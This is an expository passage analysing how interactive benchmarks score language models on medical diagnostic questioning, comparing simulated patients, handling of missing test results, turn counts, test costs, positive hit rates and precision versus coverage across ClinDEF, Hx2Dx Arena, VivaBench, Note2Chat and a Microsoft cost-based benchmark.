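A talkative patient makes poor questioning look good. If Lund answered "How are you?" with the sudden onset, the stabbing pain, the sore calf and a long flight the week before, a model could have most of the history after one turn and would appear more efficient than a model that had asked three careful questions. Ravenda and colleagues therefore instruct their patient to answer briefly and volunteer nothing.

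A terse patient distorts the scores in the other direction. Doctors often begin with an open question because patients mention things the doctor would not have thought to ask about. In Hx2Dx Arena, this good habit can look like a wasted turn.

Invented test results can mislead, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether they did. One of ClinDEF's published transcripts concerns a child with rickets, a disease of growing bones usually caused by a lack of vitamin D. Llama 4 Scout suspected a calcium deficiency and ordered a blood test, and the examiner agent reported normal calcium. The model dropped the idea and eventually diagnosed a disorder of the autonomic nervous system. Calcium can be normal in rickets, so the result was medically possible, and a better doctor would have gone on to X-ray the child's wrists. But the transcript does not show whether the normal calcium was part of the case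 or the examiner agent invented it.

VivaBench's default of "normal" is riskier because it can mislead a model that orders a sensible test. Suppose Lund were a real patient whose doctors went straight to the CT scan and never measured her D-dimer. If VivaBench counts D-dimer as a common test, it would report a normal level. Doctors use a normal D-dimer to help rule out an embolism, so the model would receive a false pertinent negative.

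ClinDEF returns normal results for tests unrelated to the patient's disease, so an abnormal result almost always points towards it. In a hospital, ordering twenty tests tends to produce one or two abnormal results that mean nothing. Ordering tests indiscriminately therefore works better in ClinDEF than it would on a ward.

If Hx2Dx Arena had no D-dimer result for Lund, it would report the test as unavailable. This adds nothing false to the conversation, but the model has used a turn on a reasonable request. That matters little when the model has 50 turns, but ROUNDS-Bench allows only ten, so the same request would use a tenth of them.

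Marking some tests "unavailable" also reveals which ones the original doctors ordered. If a model requests a rare antibody test and gets any result, even a negative one, that result shows that somebody thought the test worth ordering. A model could in principle request the decisive test for one disease after another and see which ones return results.

A Microsoft benchmark, also built from *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, avoids this hint by inventing results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a "Gatekeeper", a language model that holds the case file and refuses vague requests. When a test is not in the file, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case and does not reveal that the result is invented. However, it also has access to the final diagnosis, which could influence the results it invents. The researchers asked physicians to check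 508 of its replies, both real and invented, for faults such as clues to the diagnosis and results of tests that nobody had ordered.

"Unavailable" seems the safest of these rules for measuring how a model investigates. A false result can mislead the model for the rest of the consultation, whereas a missing one usually just uses up a turn, which designers could choose not to count.

### Checks on ClinDEF's simulator

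In one of two checks on their simulator, Tang and colleagues had five people with clinical training, three of them practising physicians, read the same 200 simulated cases and settle each judgement by majority vote. The readers found that two cases (1.0%) leaked the diagnosis and 13 (6.5%) were unrealistic. At that rate, about 100 of the 1,500 test cases would be unrealistic. These results show that Tang and colleagues claim too much when they write that their design guarantees that errors in reasoning come from the tested model and not from the environment.

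The reviewers also defined a leak narrowly. Their instructions excluded symptom descriptions that did not name the disease and test results that naturally contain the diagnosis. In one published transcript, the correct answer is lens dislocation, and the examiner's report on the sixth turn reads "Lens edge displaced, partial dislocation." A real eye examination report might read this way, and the model did have to request it, but the case required almost no reasoning after that.

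In another transcript, the patient has neurofibromatosis, a genetic disease that causes growths on nerves. The patient opens by mentioning "café-au-lait spots", the medical name for flat brown patches that are a classic sign of the disease. Few patients would use the term, and the patient agent's instructions forbid textbook language. Gemini 2.5 Pro put neurofibromatosis first on its list before asking any questions, but this doesn't count as a leak either.

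The reviewers, who knew the diagnosis, judged realism by whether the replies matched the disease's typical presentation. Real patients often don't present typically, so a genuine but unusual patient might have failed this check.

For the second check, Tang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 in the patient and examiner roles, first with Gemini 3 Pro and then with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They kept the cases the same, ranked the 15 tested models by accuracy under each simulator, and measured how well the rankings agreed. The usual measure for this is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

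$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the number of places a model moves between two rankings. The three correlations ran from 0.946 to 0.964. With 15 models the denominator is 3,360, so a correlation of 0.946 means the squared moves add up to about 30. Seven models, including the top four, kept the same rank under all three simulators, so the other eight must have moved roughly two places each. Several models in the middle of the table had almost the same accuracy, so chance alone would cause some reshuffling.

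This is good evidence that ClinDEF's accuracy ranking depends little on which model plays the patient, but not that the scores themselves are stable. If Gemini played a more talkative patient and every tested model gained ten points, the rankings would still match. All three simulators presumably followed the same instructions, so a flaw in those instructions would affect them all.

The check also does not cover the process scores, which are probably less stable than accuracy. A more talkative patient agent can shorten every consultation. The patient agent also labels each of its own replies as a positive or negative finding, and one simulator might label "a bit tired, maybe" as positive and another as negative. Two simulators could then lead to the same diagnoses but different counts of positive and negative findings. The transcripts from these reruns should be enough to test this, but Tang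 and colleagues report only the accuracy rankings.

### New patients or published ones

ClinDEF uses invented patients partly to deal with contamination, which happens when test cases appear in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall the answer instead of working it out, which would distort process scores as well as accuracy. For example, a model that recognises a published case from its first few details can go straight to the decisive test and so appear highly efficient.

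It is unclear how much contamination affects these benchmarks. When models had to ask for information in ROUNDS-Bench, most averaged over 50% on cases taken from exam questions but under 35% on cases from published case reports. Zhan and colleagues think this is partly because the models had probably seen similar exam questions in training. But exam questions also describe more typical patients and contain fewer distracting details, which would make them easier even for a model that had never seen them.

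Chiu and colleagues tested directly for memorisation by giving each model the title and first sentence of a case report used in VivaBench and asking it to reproduce the second. The results bore little resemblance to the originals, and a manual review of the closest tenth found no exact matches. The models also could not reliably name the journals or authors. This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but a model could still have learned from a report that an unusual combination of symptoms was caused by a particular disease, without being able to quote the report.

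In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that public medical tests overstate what models can do. They had a language model turn existing cases, mostly in Chinese, into new questions with traps added, such as a patient who has already settled on the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over its top one, three and five answers, fell from 73.8% on the original cases to 67.7% on the new ones. The ten other models in the comparison also lost accuracy.

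The traps may explain much of that fall, however, since the questions were easier without them. The researchers also tried an older method that mainly rewords and reframes the existing questions, and nearly every model scored slightly higher. If the models had relied heavily on memorised wording, one would expect their scores to fall, though a reworded question may still be close enough to the original for a model to recall it. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that generated questions can be of decent quality. Experts rated theirs 3.89 out of 5, against 3.97 for the originals.

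No model can have memorised Maria Lund's case, but every model has probably read about pulmonary embolism. ClinDEF builds her case from an encyclopedia passage about the condition, so she is likely to have the symptoms that such passages list. A model that asks about each of the textbook symptoms will get more useful answers from her than from many real patients. Tang and colleagues accept that invented cases can't reproduce the complexity of real cases, which they still call the gold standard.

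Synthetic patients are therefore better for testing whether a model can question someone whose case it hasn't already seen, and real ones are better for testing whether it can handle an illness that differs from the textbook description. Real cases published after a model's training ended would test both. The cases in Hx2Dx Arena run up to June 2026, and Ravenda and colleagues suggest comparing results by publication date, though they have not done so. Few such cases exist, and fewer qualify for each new model because it is trained on more recent text.

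## Counting turns and tests, and judging when to stop

The simplest process score counts the turns in a consultation. In Maria Lund's case, the model asked three questions, ordered two tests and named the embolism on its sixth turn. Another model might need twelve turns to reach the same diagnosis. Its six extra turns could be repetition or questions that rule out pneumonia and a heart attack, but the count would be the same either way.

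Researchers count in several ways:

- total turns, from the opening complaint to the diagnosis;
- turns or questions up to a correct diagnosis, which leaves out the failed cases;
- the number of tests, or their price;
- accuracy after each turn, which requires a provisional diagnosis at every step.

### Averages that leave out the hard cases

Suppose two models each see 100 patients, 50 with easy cases and 50 with hard ones, and have at most 15 turns per patient. Both models solve every easy case in four turns. Model A gets every hard case wrong, while Model B solves 40 of them in ten turns each.

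| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Average turns, correct cases only | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Average turns, cases that both solved | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average turns, with each failure counted as 15 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Correct within 5 turns | 50% | 50% |
| Correct within 10 turns | 50% | 90% |

B was never slower than A with any patient both diagnosed correctly, but A looks much faster when each model's average covers only the cases it got right. B's average is higher because it includes 40 patients A did not diagnose correctly. A model can therefore improve its score on this measure by getting worse at hard cases.

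Counting each failure as the full 15 turns reverses the order, but the result then depends on the limit. With a limit of 50 turns, the averages would be 27 for A and 11 for B. This method also scores a wrong diagnosis no worse than a slow one.

ClinDEF is exposed to this problem. Tang and colleagues define total turns as the number "required to reach a correct diagnosis", which suggests an average over correct cases. But their pseudocode counts turns for every consultation that ends in a diagnosis, right or wrong. Under either rule, the longest consultations, those cut off at the 15-turn limit, lower the model's accuracy but are left out of its average turn count.

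*A benchmark for evaluating diagnostic questioning efficiency of LLMs in patient conversations* (Aperstein, 2026) introduces a similar measure called mean questions to correct diagnosis. Its benchmark, Q4Dx, consists of synthetic patient cases, each in three versions with 100%, 80% or 50% of the relevant symptoms shown. Cases the model never solves have no question count to average, so this measure means little without the share of cases solved.

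### Do longer consultations end in better diagnoses?

ClinDEF's results table has an arrow beside the turn count to show that lower is better. These are six of its 15 models:

| Model | Average turns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.86 | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.34 | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.66 | 48.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.07 | 55.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.57 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.27 | 71.7% |

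DeepSeek-R1 took the fewest turns of all 15 and GPT-4.1-mini the most. The text of the paper gives slightly different figures for these two, 4.41 and 8.37. (The first of those happens to be the difference between the two numbers in the table, so it may be a slip.)

The five most accurate models also took the most turns. Spearman's correlation between turns and accuracy, calculated here, is 0.69 using the full table and 0.71 using the figures in the text. So models that score worse on ClinDEF's turn measure tend to diagnose more accurately.

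That doesn't prove that the extra turns helped. A weak model may ask few questions and also reason badly, and making it ask more would not fix its reasoning. Llama 4 Scout took more turns than GPT-4o and was less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o are the easiest to compare, because their accuracy was almost equal and DeepSeek-R1 took about one and a half fewer turns. When accuracy differs, the turn count alone doesn't show which model was more efficient.

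In VivaBench, Chiu and colleagues report between 5.5 and 8.9 actions per case for six models, and the rank correlation between number of actions and accuracy is again about 0.7. With so few models, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

In Hx2Dx Arena, by contrast, Ravenda and colleagues found that the number of turns did not track accuracy. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used almost all of their 50 turns, yet Luna diagnosed nearly twice as many cases correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout both finished after about 20 to 25 turns, and they also differed widely in accuracy. The turn counts for Luna and Gemma mainly reflect the limit, and it is unknown how long either would have continued without it.

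Ravenda and colleagues also compared each model's successful consultations with its failed ones. Consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the others, and for most models they were slightly longer, typically by one to a few turns, with about one more test. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that a lack of investigative effort does not explain the failures.

This goes further than the evidence allows. A hard case makes a model ask more questions and also makes it more likely to be wrong, so failed cases would involve more questions even if every extra question helped. Similarly, hospital patients who have the most scans tend to be the sickest, but that isn't a reason to avoid scans. The most accurate model in Hx2Dx Arena, GLM 5.3 Flash, also requested far more tests than any other.

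The results from ClinDEF and Hx2Dx Arena are compatible. A model that commits to a diagnosis after four turns has hardly taken a history, so one more question may well reveal something important, whereas a model on its thirtieth turn has probably already asked the most useful questions. ClinDEF mostly compares models that stop early, and Hx2Dx Arena mostly compares models that have already asked many questions. Measuring how much extra turns help, though, requires varying the number of turns for the same model and the same patient.

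### Diagnosing from part of a conversation

One way to do that is to shorten the transcripts of finished conversations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) had primary care physicians and AMIE, a Google system trained for medical conversation, interview the same patient actors by text chat. They then cut the transcripts off after various numbers of turns, had AMIE list the likely diagnoses from each shortened version, and checked how often the right disease was among the first three.

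Accuracy levelled off within the first ten turns for both the physicians' interviews and AMIE's, and the two accuracy curves were similar at every length. AMIE made the diagnoses from both sets of transcripts, so any difference between the curves would have come from the information collected, not from how well each interviewer interpreted it.

Doctors may still need more than ten turns, because top-three accuracy is a coarse measure. Joseph Shorr's doctor could list both heart attack and aortic dissection among the top three diagnoses from the start. Asking how the pain began could then make dissection much less likely without changing the top-three score. Text chat also limits accuracy, because the patient can describe symptoms but can't supply the result of a scan. Some of the later turns presumably served other purposes, such as answering the patient's questions.

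Cutting transcripts short also underestimates what a doctor could do in a short consultation. A doctor who expects twenty minutes may begin with open questions and background, but would probably go straight to the most urgent questions if told to expect only five.

Q4Dx has a related measure, inquire sequence efficiency, which reflects how quickly the simulated doctor's intermediate diagnoses converge on the right one during the conversation. *Asking the Right Questions*, which presents the same benchmark, describes the goal as an accurate diagnosis from as few and as short questions as possible. Including length makes sense, because a model could otherwise pack several questions into one.

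A model can converge on the right diagnosis well before it stops asking questions. Suppose two models each ask nine questions before committing to a diagnosis. The first puts the right disease at the top of its list after three questions and keeps it there, while the second does so only after the eighth. An examiner with the answer key can see that the first model's last six questions didn't change its diagnosis, but the model had no key, and those questions may have made the diagnosis safe to act on. A score that rewards early convergence also rewards lucky guesses, especially when the patient has the most common disease for the complaint.

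### Putting a price on tests

ClinDEF counts a question about a cough and a biopsy as one turn each. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the Microsoft paper with the "Gatekeeper", instead measures each consultation in dollars. A visit to the doctor costs $300 and covers any number of questions in a row. Ordering a test ends the visit and adds the test's price to the total. A language model translates the order into the billing codes that American hospitals use, and the software looks up the codes in one large health system's 2023 price list.

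The main results come from 2025, so the models are old:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's own system, has a single model (here OpenAI's o3) play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against expensive tests that are unlikely to help. The physicians were generalists who saw only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases and could not look anything up.

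Accuracy and cost should be reported together because neither is enough to judge a system. GPT-4o was cheaper than o3 but much less accurate. The researchers call such savings a false economy, since weaker models overlooked some diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded them. The low-cost version of MAI-DxO, however, was more accurate than plain o3 at less than a third of the cost.

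One case shows how a question can replace a test. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a laboratory test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. A count of turns would not distinguish that decisive question from any other.

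The comparison is a little unfair to o3. The plain models had instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of money, while MAI-DxO had instructions to economise. Part of the difference in cost may therefore come from the instructions rather than from how well either system chooses tests.

The $300 rule also makes it cheaper for a model to ask all its questions before ordering any tests, although doctors often need a test result to know what to ask next. Forty questions in a row cost $300, while one question, a blood test and a follow-up question about the result cost $600 plus the price of the test.

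Price is only a rough stand-in for the burden on a patient. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out discomfort, risk and waiting time, and that prices vary between countries and hospitals. One of the main reasons clinicians limit testing is that tests can suggest a disease that isn't there. The benchmark cannot measure how often this would happen with a model that orders many tests, because its cases include no healthy patients.

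*DxDirector* instead counts the operations, such as examinations and laboratory tests, that human physicians have to carry out for the model. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, an earlier account of the same system by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), describes using this workload in training as well. When two approaches are equally correct, the one that requires less work from physicians earns the higher reward.

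### Limits on turns

Many of the interactive tests limit the number of turns, and the limits vary widely. Zhan and colleagues' ROUNDS-Bench allows ten turns, ClinDEF 15 and Hx2Dx Arena 50. Ten was already the usual limit for an earlier generation of programs that asked about symptoms, according to *DxFormer*, a paper describing one of them.

A tight step limit can outweigh everything else that affects a score. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested limits between one and 20 steps for an agent system called OpenManus, using 20 pilot cases. Accuracy peaked at five and seven steps, and the researchers chose five to save computing. Under that limit, GPT-4.1 diagnosed 1.4% of the full set of exam cases correctly, and MedGemma, a medical model, ran out of steps in every case. In ClinDEF, GPT-4.1 took 6.35 turns on average and diagnosed 69.5% of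 cases correctly. The two benchmarks use different cases, but the most likely explanation for the 1.4% is that GPT-4.1 was usually still investigating when its steps ran out.

Scores also depend on what happens when a model reaches the limit. ClinDEF records a failure. Hx2Dx Arena makes the model give a diagnosis with the information it has, so a model that keeps asking questions can still score. Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026), in *Doctorina MedBench*, drop unfinished consultations from the comparison. They work for the company that makes Doctorina, the system under test, and six of the seven unfinished runs were Doctorina's. Counting those six as wrong would lower its accuracy from 91.3% to about 89%.

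Unfinished cases arguably deserve some leniency, because Kozlova and colleagues explain that Doctorina may decline to finish when it lacks the information for a safe answer. A doctor who says "I don't know yet, we need a scan" has done better than one who guesses wrong. But a model that often declines is of little use, so the share of unfinished cases should be reported alongside the accuracy figure.

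### Stopping as a skill

A good doctor stops once further questions and tests are unlikely to change what happens next. After the scan has shown a blocked artery in Lund's lung, asking whether she has a cough will not change her treatment. The doctor who never asks how Shorr's pain began stops too early, because the answer could show that Shorr needs a scan of his aorta.

A model can therefore stop too early with some patients and too late with others, and its average turn count can still look sensible because the two errors offset each other.

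Chiu and colleagues tried to count one of these errors directly. They used a language model to sort VivaBench failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor choice of hypotheses | 348 |
| Premature closure | 291 |
| Inadequate tests | 90 |
| Errors in the diagnosis code | 9 |

Premature closure accounts for 39% of the 738 failures in the table, a substantial share that agrees with the older research on doctors. The count is rough, though. Chiu and colleagues do not report how many cases they reviewed (the paper has an "X" where the number should be), so one can't tell how often models settle on a diagnosis too early. They also do not report checking the sorting of failures against a doctor's judgement.

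The two largest categories are also hard to tell apart. If a model's hypotheses don't include dissection, it has no reason to ask how the pain began. Such a case fits both categories, because the model chose its hypotheses poorly and also stopped before looking for the finding that could refute its diagnosis. A different classifier could reasonably move dozens of cases from one row to the other.

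Stopping early is especially damaging in VivaBench because the consultation has two stages. The model interviews and examines the patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, and then moves on to tests. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only two requests in the first stage and 1.5 in the second. It ranked the right disease first in 12% of cases after the first stage and 23% at the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about twice as many first-stage requests and reached 17% and then 35%.

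Most of these tests give the model little reason to stop at the right time. Hx2Dx Arena does not penalise a model for using all 50 turns, so using them all is a sensible strategy. The prompt that Tang and colleagues published for ClinDEF's doctor does not include the 15-turn limit or any preference for short consultations, whereas a student in an OSCE knows that they have eight minutes.

Doctorina MedBench sets an expected number of exchanges for each case, with some leeway. Kozlova and colleagues do not treat a shorter dialogue as better if the history is incomplete or the diagnosis is missed. Doctorina averaged 11.85 exchanges with the patient. GPT-5 with a basic prompt averaged 0.66, so it often diagnosed from the opening message alone. GPT-5 fell outside the expected range in 242 of 254 cases, so the range evidently penalises consultations that are too short. Doctorina fell outside it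 in 140 cases, which suggests that the expected numbers also need revising.

GPT-5 still got 86.6% of the diagnoses right, compared with 91.3% for Doctorina. When the opening message reveals that much, an evaluation can hardly show whether a model can judge when to stop.

A more direct test would change when the model stops. After the model commits to a diagnosis, researchers could make it continue for five more turns and diagnose again. If its accuracy rises, it had been stopping too early. They could also remove the last few turns and have the model diagnose from the rest, as Tu and colleagues did. If accuracy stays the same, those turns did not improve the diagnosis, though they may have given the model good reason to be more confident in it.

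### Accuracy at a fixed budget

A single number that combines turns and accuracy, such as turns per correct diagnosis, can favour guessing. A model that guesses on its first turn and is right 40% of the time would score 1/0.4, or 2.5, where lower is better. If ClinDEF's averages cover all cases, DeepSeek-R1 would score 6.1 and GPT-4.1-mini 11.5, so the guessing model would rank best despite having the lowest accuracy of the three.

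A better method is to fix the number of turns and compare accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy at budget } b = \frac{\text{cases diagnosed correctly within } b \text{ turns}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Every case stays in the denominator, so failing the hard ones can't raise a model's score. In the example of models A and B, this measure correctly shows a tie at five turns and a clear win for B at ten. Repeating the test at, say, 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns produces a curve, and a hospital can use it to find the score for the number of turns its patients have time for.

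For the comparison to be fair, the model has to be told its budget in advance and has to give a diagnosis when the budget runs out. Each budget then needs its own run, which multiplies the amount of testing. Cutting one long transcript at several points takes fewer runs, but it measures how the model performs when planning for a longer conversation.

The same method works with money. The Microsoft results come close to it, since the physicians, GPT-4o and the low-cost version of MAI-DxO all spent an average of about $2,400 to $3,000 per case and can be compared on accuracy. But a system can keep its average low while spending heavily on a few patients, so a true budget would cap the spending on each case.

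Raw counts are still needed when the budget is fixed. Questions and tests need separate totals, because ten questions are a much smaller burden than ten scans. The share of cases that hit the limit shows whether the limit affected the result. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), which presents a benchmark of 3,000 simulated patients, keeps efficiency separate from task success, questioning skill, conversation and the patient's experience, so a reader can see when a model has saved time but missed the diagnosis.

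## Counting useful and ruled-out findings

A turn count takes no account of what a model learned in each turn. ClinDEF therefore also counts findings. Its simulator labels each reply as positive or negative, and Tang and colleagues combine the two counts into a *positive hit rate*, which they intend as a measure of precise questioning:

$$\text{positive hit rate} = \frac{\text{positive findings}}{\text{positive findings} + \text{negative findings}}$$

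Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.17 positive and 2.22 negative findings per case, so its hit rate is 5.17/7.39, or about 70%. Across the 15 models, the rate ranges from 54% (Qwen3-8B) to 71% (Claude Sonnet 4). The published rates match those calculated from totals over all cases rather than by averaging each case's rate, so a consultation with 24 findings counts four times as much as one with six.

Models with a higher hit rate also tend to diagnose more accurately (Spearman's correlation, calculated here, is 0.65). This is probably partly because a model's first guess affects both measures. A model that guesses the right disease from the opening complaint, then asks about its typical symptoms, will hear "yes" more often than one that guesses wrong.

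The number of negative findings, by contrast, is almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of about −0.2). Of the two most accurate models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-fewest negative findings and GPT-4.1-mini had the most.

### How a reply gets its label

ClinDEF prompts its patient agent to judge whether the question is relevant to the disease and whether the patient has the symptom. But under the rule that follows, the reply depends only on relevance, positive if the question is relevant and negative if it isn't.

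Suppose a model asks Maria Lund whether she has coughed up blood, and she says no. The question is a sensible way to check for a clot in the lung, so her answer is a positive finding under the rule. But the prompt's own example classes "I don't feel dizzy at all" as negative, and by that example her answer would be negative too.

In the published transcripts, absent symptoms generally seem to count as negative findings. The negative count therefore mixes pertinent negatives with answers to irrelevant questions, so Lund's "no" about coughing up blood counts the same as a "no" about itchy toes.

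Tang and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether negative findings are good or bad. They define the count as reflecting how far the model has ruled out conditions the patient doesn't have, so a higher count should be better. But an arrow in their results table marks fewer as better, and every negative finding lowers the hit rate. GPT-4.1-mini had the most negative findings, at 4.60 per case, which makes it the best model by the definition and the worst by the arrow.

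The examiner agent has no rule for classifying test results, only an example with two normal results. In the example, a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, counts as positive, and a normal blood test for inflammation counts as negative. In one published transcript, about a patient with a lung disease caused by dust, the ECG result has the same wording as in the example, "Sinus rhythm, normal heart rate." The published totals for that consultation, four positive and seven negative findings, add up only if this ECG counted as negative.

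The case of the child with rickets raises a similar problem. Llama 4 Scout's consultation had one positive finding and 12 negative ones. The transcript fits those totals if "consumes little dairy" was the positive finding and the lack of calcium supplements was a negative one. Too little calcium can cause rickets, so that "negative" would be one of the few useful clues the model obtained.

### Several questions in one turn

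ClinDEF's prompt allows the tested model only one question per turn. GPT-4.1-mini nevertheless collected 12.57 findings in 8.27 turns, or about 1.5 per turn. The rate is about 1.7 without the last turn, which gives the diagnosis and yields no finding. The models evidently combine several questions into one, as when Llama 4 Scout asked about fever, cough and weight loss together. The patient agent answers each part separately, and each answer gets its own label.

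The number of turns can therefore differ from the number of questions, and a model that breaks the rule looks faster than one that keeps it. Qwen3-8B used a third fewer turns than Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.32 versus 6.57) but collected slightly more findings (7.49 versus 7.39). It averaged 1.7 findings per turn, the most of any model, while Gemini averaged 1.1, the fewest.

Bundling several symptoms into one question also changes the hit rate. A question about fever, cough and weight loss can add three negative findings, while "Have you noticed anything else?" might add only one, no matter how much the patient says.

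### A careful doctor with a lower score

Suppose ClinDEF's simulator plays Joseph Shorr, the man with chest pain, who is having a heart attack. A hasty doctor suspects this at once and asks only about the usual signs of a heart attack. A careful doctor asks the same questions, then three more to check for other diseases.

| Question | Shorr's answer | Likely label | Hasty doctor | Careful doctor |
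|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it feel like pressure? | Yes | Positive | Asks | Asks |
| Does it spread to your left arm? | Yes | Positive | Asks | Asks |
| Are you sweating? | Yes | Positive | Asks | Asks |
| Do you feel sick? | Yes | Positive | Asks | Asks |
| Do you have high blood pressure? | Yes | Positive | Asks | Asks |
| Did the pain start suddenly? | No | Negative | | Asks |
| Is it worse when you breathe in? | No | Negative | | Asks |
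| Does it burn after meals? | No | Negative | | Asks |
| **Positive hit rate** | | | **5/5 = 100%** | **5/8 = 63%** |

The three extra answers make an aortic dissection, a clot in the lung and acid reflux less likely, but they also lower the careful doctor's score by 37 percentage points, to 63%. A muddled doctor who asked the first five questions and then asked about itchy toes, hair loss and ringing in the ears would get the same score.

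If the next patient with chest pain has a dissection, the hasty doctor could ask the same five questions and get a high hit rate by hearing "yes" to most of them. The doctor could still diagnose a heart attack, which would put the patient in serious danger.

The wording of a question can also change the hit rate. If the careful doctor asks whether the pain came on "suddenly or gradually", Shorr's answer, "gradually", describes a symptom he has, so the simulator may well label it positive. That would raise the hit rate to 75%, although the doctor would learn the same thing from either wording.

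ClinDEF's transcripts on lens dislocation and neurofibromatosis show a similar contrast. After an eye examination reveals the displaced lens, GPT-4.1-mini uses eight more turns to check for other damage and for a cause, such as an injury or inherited disease. It ends with eight positive and 16 negative findings, a hit rate of 33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirms neurofibromatosis in seven turns, with five positive findings and one negative, a hit rate of 83%.

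Both diagnoses were correct. ClinDEF's separate rubric for consultation quality gave GPT-4.1-mini 81 out of 100 and Gemini 66. The patients were different, so the scores are not a fair comparison of the models, but the two measures clearly use different standards for a good consultation.

Eight of GPT-4.1-mini's 16 negatives concern known causes of a dislocated lens, including injury and inherited disorders that also affect the joints or skin. If those counted as useful, its hit rate would double to 67%. Some of its positives added little, because three eye examinations reported the same displaced lens and each seems to have counted as a new positive finding. A model can apparently raise its hit rate by confirming the same finding repeatedly.

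A very low hit rate may still be a useful sign that a model is pursuing the wrong diseases, as Llama 4 Scout was in the rickets case, where its rate was 1 in 13, or 8%. A very high rate is harder to interpret because it could come from expert questioning, an easy case or premature closure.

A third label for negative findings that count against a plausible rival diagnosis would help. ClinDEF already has some of the material for this, since its prompt for generating patients includes an instruction to give physical signs whose absence helps distinguish the disease from others. The labelling rules don't use these signs.

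### Precision and coverage

Another approach is to write a list of relevant findings for each case before the test begins. *Precision* is the share of the model's requests that are on the list. *Coverage*, which most papers call recall, is the share of the list that the model requested. Chiu and colleagues use both in VivaBench:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|K_{\text{requested}} \cap K_{\text{relevant}}|}{|K_{\text{requested}}|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|K_{\text{requested}} \cap K_{\text{relevant}}|}{|K_{\text{relevant}}|}$$

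Here $K_{\text{requested}}$ is the set of findings the model requested, $K_{\text{relevant}}$ is the list, and each numerator is the number of findings in both.

Suppose the list for Lund has eight items: the sudden onset, the stabbing pain, the sore calf, a long flight, the contraceptive pill, a fast pulse, the raised D-dimer and the blocked artery on the scan. The model that diagnosed her in six turns asked for five of these and nothing else, so its precision is 100% and its coverage is 63%. A more thorough model asks for all eight and also about fever and a cough, neither of which she has. Its precision is 80% and its coverage is 100%.

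Fever and a cough would point towards pneumonia, so their absence is useful. If the list includes these absences, the thorough model's precision rises to 100% and the quick model's coverage falls to 50%. A model can therefore score higher on precision and coverage by ruling findings out, but only if the people who write the list include pertinent negatives.

In VivaBench, the list consists of the findings that support a diagnosis. The case files record some absent symptoms, such as a patient's denial of breathlessness, but these help a model's score only if the annotators counted them as support. Chiu and colleagues calculate the two measures separately for the interview and the tests. They calculate each one twice, once for the diseases the model proposed and once for everything relevant in the case.

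They found that precision was generally higher than coverage, though they show the values only in a plot. They conclude that models are selective but often miss relevant details. Models did better at choosing questions and examinations than at choosing tests, and sometimes ordered obscure tests, such as genetic ones.

Comparing precision with coverage is less informative than it seems, because both fractions have the same numerator. Precision is therefore higher whenever the model requests fewer findings than the list contains, which happens with any short interview and long list, however good the questions are. DeepSeek-R1 made three or four requests per case and could hardly have covered a detailed case report, even though one request can return several findings.

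Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Note2Chat*, give actual numbers. They built simulated patients from hospital discharge notes covering ten diseases, and the findings in each note's account of the illness serve as the list. Their precision is the number of listed findings obtained, divided by the number of turns. These are five of the 12 models they tested on 500 patients:

| Model | Turns | Precision | Coverage | Correct diagnosis |
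|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.9 | 34.1% | 13.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 33.0% | 15.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 30.5% | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9 | 26.7% | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| Note2Chat-ST | 17.3 | 54.5% | 46.2% | 70.0% |

Judging by these averages, a note contains about 20 findings. Precision is therefore higher than coverage for every model that took fewer than 20 turns and lower for every model that took more.

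The team trained its own model, Note2Chat-ST, on notes about the same ten diseases. Among the ten models the team did not train, Qwen3-8B had the highest precision but the second-lowest accuracy. It probably asked the obvious opening questions, which usually produce a finding, and stopped before reaching harder ones. A benchmark that reported only precision would rank Qwen3-8B above GPT-4o.

Coverage has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by asking about everything. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, an average that is high only when precision and coverage are both high. In training, they multiplied part of the reward for a correct diagnosis by coverage, so a lucky guess after two questions received little reward. An evaluation could do the same to discourage premature closure.

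### Who writes the list

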